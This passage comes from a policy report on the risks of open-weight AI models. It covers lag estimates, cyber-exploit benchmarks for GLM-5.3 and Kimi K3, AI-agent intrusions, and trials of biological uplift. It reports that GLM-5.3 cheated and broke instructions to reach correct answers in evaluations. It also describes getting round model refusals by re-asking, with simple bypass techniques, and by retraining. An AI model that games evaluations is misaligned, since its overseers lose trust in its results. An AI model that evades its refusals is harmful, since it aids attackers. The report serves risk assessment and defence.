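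Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up slightly from its earlier average of three months for 2023 to October 2025. By AISI's measure, however, the cyber lag shrank.

| Source | What it measured | Published | Lag |
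|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, best open models | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattacks | July 2026 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
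| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was most similar to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in cyberattacks. Its two lags come from those release dates. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Index scores measure the difference in points instead of months. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, scored 46. Its index gives equal weight to office work, programming, science, and a general category that includes factual knowledge.

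### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train or adjust a model to do well on a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions end up in its training data. Private tests make this much harder. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two with private questions, and put it eight months behind. On a public test of advanced science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

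Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem when it revised its index in October. Tests that are private or have hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, and the gap between the best closed and open models went from 3 points to 12. The two versions use different scales, so the gap didn't necessarily quadruple, but the older version probably overstated how well open models compared with closed ones. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suspects that their developers put more effort into the public ones.

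Researchers also have to decide when one model has caught up with another. For each day of its study, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores vary by chance, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled them and recalculated its index. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient test, the lag was four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright increased the lag to six months.

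CAISI instead estimates a model's ability from its results on individual tasks, much as examiners do when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. In its formula, a model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

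CAISI's trend lines also compare American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones. The two comparisons overlap only partly, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Open models can lag closed ones by only a short time and still be much less capable. The programmer yaroslavvb points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the June version of Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag measures how long open models took to reach a level they have already reached, so it can't show how long they will take to match the newest closed model. AISI makes this reservation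 about its own result, since two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and no open model had yet matched them. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well below the strongest closed models when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared.

The risk can also grow while open models stay the same number of months behind the frontier, because they may pass the point at which they become useful to a criminal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

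All these measurements leave out models that developers have not released. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the true gap. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open model matches it in September. The published lag is four months, but the true gap is eight. The extra four months help defenders such as hospitals and software companies only if the company gives them early access to the model or uses it to protect them.

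Attackers' hardware also matters, because they have to own, rent or steal machines that can run the leading open models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched frontier performance within a year. A criminal who wants to avoid hosting companies may therefore have to wait several months longer than the lags in the table.

### How long defenders are exposed

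AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and begin on the day a closed model first makes it possible. If an open model catches up after seven months, they are exposed for two months, and if it catches up after four, they are exposed for five. The nine months are an assumption, and the real figure will vary between organisations.

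| Months defenders need | Exposed if the lag is 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Whether the lag is three months or eight matters a great deal to an organisation that needs six or nine months to prepare, but not at all to one that needs only three. If the lag is five months, a bank that can prepare in three has two months to spare. A hospital that needs eighteen months is exposed for thirteen, and would still be exposed for ten if the lag were eight.

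The illustration makes several simplifying assumptions. If defenders have no access to the closed model, or don't start work for two months, their exposure grows by two months. If attackers need a month to learn how to use the open model, defenders' exposure shrinks by a month. Defenders also make progress gradually, so the last month of exposure should be less dangerous than the first. And if attackers can already get past the closed model's safeguards, some of the danger exists before the open release, so the release adds less.

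Delaying a release helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If one developer waits three months and a rival publishes an equivalent model after one, defenders gain one month.

### Whether many small steps add up

When a developer compares a release with the status quo, that status quo includes every earlier release. The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can therefore add up to a large one that doesn't appear in any single assessment. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time at first, and each new open model adds half a percentage point. After ten releases they succeed 6% of the time. The tenth developer compares 6% with 5.5% and reports a small added risk, as the other nine did, so a rule against releases that add more than one percentage point would have permitted all ten.

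Competition makes the problem worse because two developers about to publish equally capable models can each argue that their own release adds no risk, given the other's. Each may be right, even though attackers would be worse off if neither model were released. A closed model with weak safeguards also shifts the baseline, making the next open release look safer.

One reply is that developers have to take the baseline as given, because nobody can recall models already released. Withholding a model that gives attackers nothing new would lose its benefits without making anyone safer. This argument is strong for models that follow others. An attacker who already has Kimi K3.1 Pro gains little from Ergo, except that Ergo is less than half the size and so easier to run. The argument is weaker for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, because the developer of the most capable open model sets the baseline for later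 releases.

Assessors can also choose a different baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparisons with "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines", including a release through a closed service. An assessor could, for example, compare every new model with the situation at the start of 2026 and report both the latest step and the total since then. In the example above, the tenth developer would report a latest step of half a point and a total of five points. The total is more useful to a government deciding whether to allow a series of releases, while a developer deciding about one model also needs the latest step. But with a fixed baseline, the assessor has to separate out changes in success rates that are unrelated to open models.

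Defences can accumulate as well. If defenders bring the success rate back down to 1% after each release, it will still be 1% after they respond to the tenth. But they need enough time between releases, and in the second half of 2026 Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all appeared within about four months. Defenders who needed nine months to prepare would have faced all three before they were ready for the first. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues doubted that technical defences could catch up at all, because people would keep misusing the models already in circulation.

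Benefits also add up over many releases, so an assessor who counts the total risk since a fixed date should count the total benefit over the same period. Ten releases that each save hospitals a little money or help them fix a few more flaws may together do a great deal of good, which a study of the tenth release alone would miss.

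## Cyberattacks and cyberdefence with released models

Many cyberattacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. The attacker writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and uses it to get into one machine and from there to others that hold money or data. Defenders need many of the same skills. They look for flaws to repair them, write exploits to learn which flaws are dangerous, and trace an intruder's steps after a break-in. A model that is good at this work helps both attackers and defenders, and publishing its weights makes it available to both at the same time.

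### What an attacker gains from the weights

An attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record with its provider, so the provider has a chance to notice and intervene. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state was behind the group. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified victims, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

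When a group runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider can read its requests or close its account. Investigators see only what reaches the victim's network. The model may still refuse some requests, but an attacker can keep trying in private. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

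An attacker who wants to work unseen needs hardware to run the model on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 160 gigabytes, which one well-equipped server can hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs nearly nine times as much memory. An attacker who rents a model from a hosting company loses much of the secrecy, although the company may not be checking how the model is used.

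Weak safeguards are a separate problem from published weights. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, first reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so it could still have added stricter filters for every user.

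### What open models can do in tests

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and on the 32-step corporate network task that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into an exploit. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as making the browser crash, and the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses.

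| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws for which the exploit could run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network steps completed, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed the simulation in only one run, from which UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended network without help if someone first gives it access. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was designed so that the attack could be completed.

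The American closed models were tested with their outer safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less from the closed models, and might find an open model with a lower score more useful.

GLM-5.3, which its developer Z.ai had prepared specifically for security work, followed in August. Z.ai trained it by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed those two models but beat the others Z.ai tested. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it also did less well than Western models on other security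 and programming benchmarks. By these figures GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which should suit defenders slightly more than attackers.

An outside evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks, and it succeeded at some of them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in separate evaluations the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Such cheating can make a benchmark score overstate how well the model would attack a real target, where there is no answer to copy.

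### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic published its own analysis of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The analysis compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview had worried Anthropic because it could turn separate flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

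Fasano and colleagues concluded that this head start was over, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Nearly nine in ten attempts failed, but an attacker can repeat a cheap attempt. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be 1 − (360/410)^20, or about 93%. The true figure is probably lower, since the model may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder. That is the cost of one example, and the average cost of a working exploit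 would have to include failed attempts.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past the models' safeguards with simple techniques. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and accepted that defenders can benefit from it too.

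These results have several limitations. Writing an exploit is one stage of an attack, and a criminal must still deliver it, avoid detection and make money from the break-in. Anthropic also chose the techniques for testing safeguards, and its engineers had presumably prepared Claude for many like them, so someone else might find a technique that works on Claude. But the bypass rates may understate the problem for GLM-5.3, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse. Le Fil IA reports that unlocked copies were already circulating.

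### The dispute over the study

The study renewed a public argument between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei favours caution, while Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. Newsroom America (2026) points to the substantial commercial interests involved. Anthropic's closed models compete with GLM-5.3, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

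Anthropic's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt what the study found about the model's abilities. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The Japanese institute also measured a large advance, and Z.ai itself advertised the model's skill with security flaws. Anthropic's interest matters more when people draw policy conclusions from the study, because a finding that a rival's free product is dangerous can support restrictions that would bring Anthropic customers.

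The risk from GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the argument with Huang. Because its weights are already public, releasing an equally skilled American model would add little risk and would give American defenders an alternative to a Chinese model. Releasing an American model that is clearly better at writing exploits would add more risk.

Z.ai disputes that it released the model carelessly. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them. But the screening and monitoring protect only copies run by Z.ai or by hosts that choose to add similar systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. OpenAI's president, Greg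 Brockman, responded to the launch within days by warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

Another reply is that such models add less than they appear to. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, said its own system beat Mythos in several tests. This is a fair point about skilled researchers and well-funded attackers, but it applies less to a criminal who can't write exploits or afford to hire someone who can, because a downloaded model may give that person an ability they lacked.

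### Attacks outside the laboratory

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert made this point in his newsletter Interconnects and, according to Blanco, concluded that it weakens the case for banning open models.

It does count against the most alarming prediction, that criminals would use the model to break into large numbers of organisations within weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in attacks, because an exploit doesn't show which model wrote it. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, for example, staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and could tell that an AI agent was behind them, but not whether it ran on a closed model or an open one. The public learned the answer because OpenAI announced that two of its own models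 were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). If the intruder had been a criminal with a downloaded model, no provider could have identified the model.

Hackers have used open-weight models in real attacks. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malware called LAMEHUG that was emailed to government offices. The malware used Hugging Face's hosting service to send requests to an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba, which returned commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

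The model probably added little to that attack, since a programmer could have written such commands in advance. The hackers used a hosted copy, which the host could have blocked, so they didn't get the secrecy that makes downloaded weights attractive. LAMEHUG is evidence that capable hackers will try open models, but it came about a year before models that can write difficult exploits, so we can't tell from it how much harm those models will do.

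The best-documented attacks by AI agents have involved closed models, including Claude in 2025 and OpenAI's models in July 2026. This is partly because closed models are more capable, but also because their providers keep records, while attacks with downloaded models are harder to find. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use each kind.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

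In his August essay, Mark Zuckerberg extended his argument about balanced power to computer security. He expects that if everyone has capable agents, people will find and fix flaws everywhere, making every system harder to attack. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai similarly argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of a few closed providers controlling them.

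Supporters of this view often point to how Hugging Face dealt with the July break-in. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system using language models sorted security alerts and helped reveal the intrusion. Staff then used language-model agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

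The log was full of real attack code, so closed models' safeguards blocked the analysis. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the intruder's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

This is strong evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, though it comes from a company that hosts and promotes open models. Hugging Face adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed provider could register investigators in advance and let them submit attack code, which would solve the problem of blocked requests. But registration would not keep the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines, so privacy is a stronger reason than access for defenders to run their own model.

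Hugging Face also managed with GLM-5.2, which is much worse at writing exploits than the models that followed it. In tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry, GLM-5.2 was competitive at detecting certain flaws and investigating incidents, which suggests that Hugging Face's success was not just luck. However, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) warns against concluding that the model matched Mythos at writing exploits. A developer may therefore be able to give defenders much of what they need without publishing a model with frontier attack capabilities. Defensive and offensive capabilities can't be fully separated, though, because defenders often have to try exploiting a flaw to learn whether it is dangerous.

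### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. SC Media lists operating systems and browsers among the software affected. These findings and the 10,000 from Project Glasswing support the first half of Zuckerberg's claim, that capable models can find flaws almost everywhere. But neither figure measures the benefit of publishing weights, because Z.ai did its own scanning and Anthropic's partners used a closed model.

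Finding a flaw makes users safer only once it is fixed. A maintainer has to confirm the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Models speed up the first steps more than the last. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. The list may lag behind the actual repairs, but probably not by enough to explain such a low share.

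By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but does not separate open models from closed ones. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

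Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, so defenders don't need to repair everything at once if they can identify the flaws attackers will use. A model that tests which flaws are exploitable can help them choose. But the share has stayed about the same while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too. The share may be low partly because writing an exploit used to take scarce skill. If a model can write one for tens or hundreds of dollars, attackers may find it worthwhile to exploit flaws they would once have ignored.

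When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. A user is exposed from the day attackers have an exploit until the day the user installs the fix. In the following example, with invented figures, a new model lets attackers write an exploit in 2 days instead of 30.

| Defender | Days to install a fix | Days exposed if attackers need 30 days | Days exposed if attackers need 2 days |
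|---|---|---|---|
| Home user whose browser updates itself | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Company with its own security staff | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Hospital with old equipment | 60 | 30 | 58 |

Defenders can use the model too. Suppose it helps the hospital test and install updates in 45 days instead of 60. The hospital would then be exposed for 43 days, down from 58 but still more than the 30 days before the model existed. To get back to 30 days of exposure, it would have to install the fix within 32 days.

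### When wide access helps defenders and when it helps attackers

Wide access helps defenders most when they can repair a flaw before anyone depends on the software. A programmer who scans new code before publishing it can remove flaws before attackers see them, and no users need to install a fix. A small company that can't afford a security consultant can do this with a free model. If most developers did this, new software would gradually become harder to attack, as Zuckerberg predicts. Defenders benefit almost as much when software updates itself, because its maker can send a repair to nearly all users within days.

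Zuckerberg's claim is weakest for old software. Some devices no longer receive updates from their makers, and some open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers who can't keep up with hundreds of reports. Finding another flaw in such a system may never lead to a repair, and it shows attackers where to look if word gets out. Attackers can also choose the least protected of thousands of targets, while each organisation has to protect everything it owns. More computing power helps a large bank search its systems more thoroughly than a criminal can, but it does little for a clinic with nobody to act on the results.

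Models also help with attacks that require no software flaw, such as persuading an employee to hand over a password. Fixing code doesn't stop these attacks, but a model that screens email may catch some.

Who gets access first can matter as much as how many people get it. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai announced a model of similar ability, whereas Z.ai's security partners had GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the weights became public. Two weeks may be enough to scan an important program and fix the worst flaws, but few organisations outside the partnership could have installed the fixes by then. A longer delay would help those organisations only if maintainers used the time to publish fixes.

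## Biological misuse and safeguards built into the weights

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can develop and distribute a new vaccine or drug that quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Most new vaccines and drugs take years. A lag of three to eight months between closed and open models gives software makers useful time to prepare, but it is too short to develop a new medicine.

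Biological misuse could also do much more harm than a break-in, which usually hurts one organisation and its customers. A virus that spreads from person to person could kill millions. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

However, a biological weapon has to be physically made, whereas a model can write and test a software exploit without help. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment, somewhere to work, and practical skills that people usually learn from colleagues in a lab. A model's advice covers only part of this, so much of the dispute is about how far advice can take someone without those skills.

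### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Open models have since reached a similar level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human viruses. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while the typical expert biologist scored below 31% on questions chosen to suit their own field. These tests don't measure what a person can do with a model's answers.

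*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people using models for biology tasks done only on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and worked on problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

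The effect was much smaller when people had to do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that together represent producing a virus, using a harmless one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading closed models with safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. Nobody showed either group how to use the equipment.

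Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

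Earlier studies were smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies published since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first three rows below come from that list.

| Study | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning, with or without a model | No significant benefit |
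| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 novices | Writing a laboratory plan with one of two open models | 17 of the 20 scored zero |

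The laboratory trial is the best evidence that a lack of practical skill still limited novices in 2025, but it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are less capable than the best open models of late 2026. In other ways, the task was easier than an attacker's would be, since participants did not have to find a laboratory or obtain their own materials.

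Reflection AI's trial used newer models but is less informative. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a known pandemic virus. Ten used a version of Beam, Reflection's model, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, which nobody tried out. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps a novice. But no group worked without a model, so the trial can't show how much either one helps compared with an internet search.

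The gap between the average scores in that trial, 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, comes mostly from one Kimi user who scored 56. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing two models. It is less reassuring when assessing a threat where a single success could be enough, because the best result then matters more than the typical one.

Even a large improvement in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is well above the range that Hong and colleagues found for 2025 models.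 The forecasters had no past cases of AI-enabled outbreaks to learn from, so their estimate is an informed guess.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider how others could modify the model, as well as how it behaves at release. OpenAI set the pattern for testing this in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

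Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, answered these questions by acting as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they produced versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

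Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below "High", and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High". On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI went on to release the original model's weights.

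Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI set the danger level, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model. Its result also covers only what a capable attacker could do in August 2025, and someone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can retrain it years later with better methods and data.

In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged that the model, which was closed at the time, was likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that it would materially help someone carry out an attack. On questions about the hardest steps in creating a biological threat, Muse Spark scored 50%, and three unnamed open models scored 56%, 25% and 29%. Meta launched the model only with safeguards, including refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term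 monitoring for dangerous users. Meta can't monitor people who run a downloaded copy, which made its later decision to release an open version harder.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" in November, meaning that the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Beam came eighth of 13 on a test of general molecular biology and first, by less than one point, on the questions about dangerous viruses. Reflection ran its biological tests on Beam with its refusals in place, not on a version retrained for misuse. Beam refused few of the knowledge questions, so removing its refusals would probably have changed those scores only slightly. But retraining could have added skill, as it did for gpt-oss, and testing the unmodified model can't measure that gain. In this respect, Reflection's assessment was less demanding than OpenAI's fifteen months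 earlier.

Meta and Reflection also use different standards. Meta asks whether a model is dangerous, while Reflection asks whether it is more dangerous than what people can already download. A model with Muse Spark's scores could be "high risk" by Meta's standard and "Limited" by Reflection's, because one open model already scored higher on the biological questions. OpenAI asked both questions about gpt-oss, which seems wiser for biology because small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set lower warning levels than developers of closed ones, to leave room for mistakes they can't correct later.

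### Refusals and attempts to make them last

Anyone with a model's published weights can retrain it to remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at first only well-resourced groups can do it. But a group that succeeds can then share the modified model with everyone else.

Many open models refuse few dangerous biological requests to begin with. Reflection AI gave 13 of them 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse under SecureBio's policy for ordinary users. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%, while the other ten each refused 36% or less. Refusing more did not make the models much less useful for legitimate work. Beam answered 97% of a separate set of harmless questions, only slightly fewer than the others. Such refusals can stop casual users who run a model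 unmodified, though not determined users.

Researchers have tried to make models tamper-resistant, meaning that their refusals are harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which researchers had added defences. After each attempt, the study scored how fully and usefully the model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. It counted only attempts that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker.

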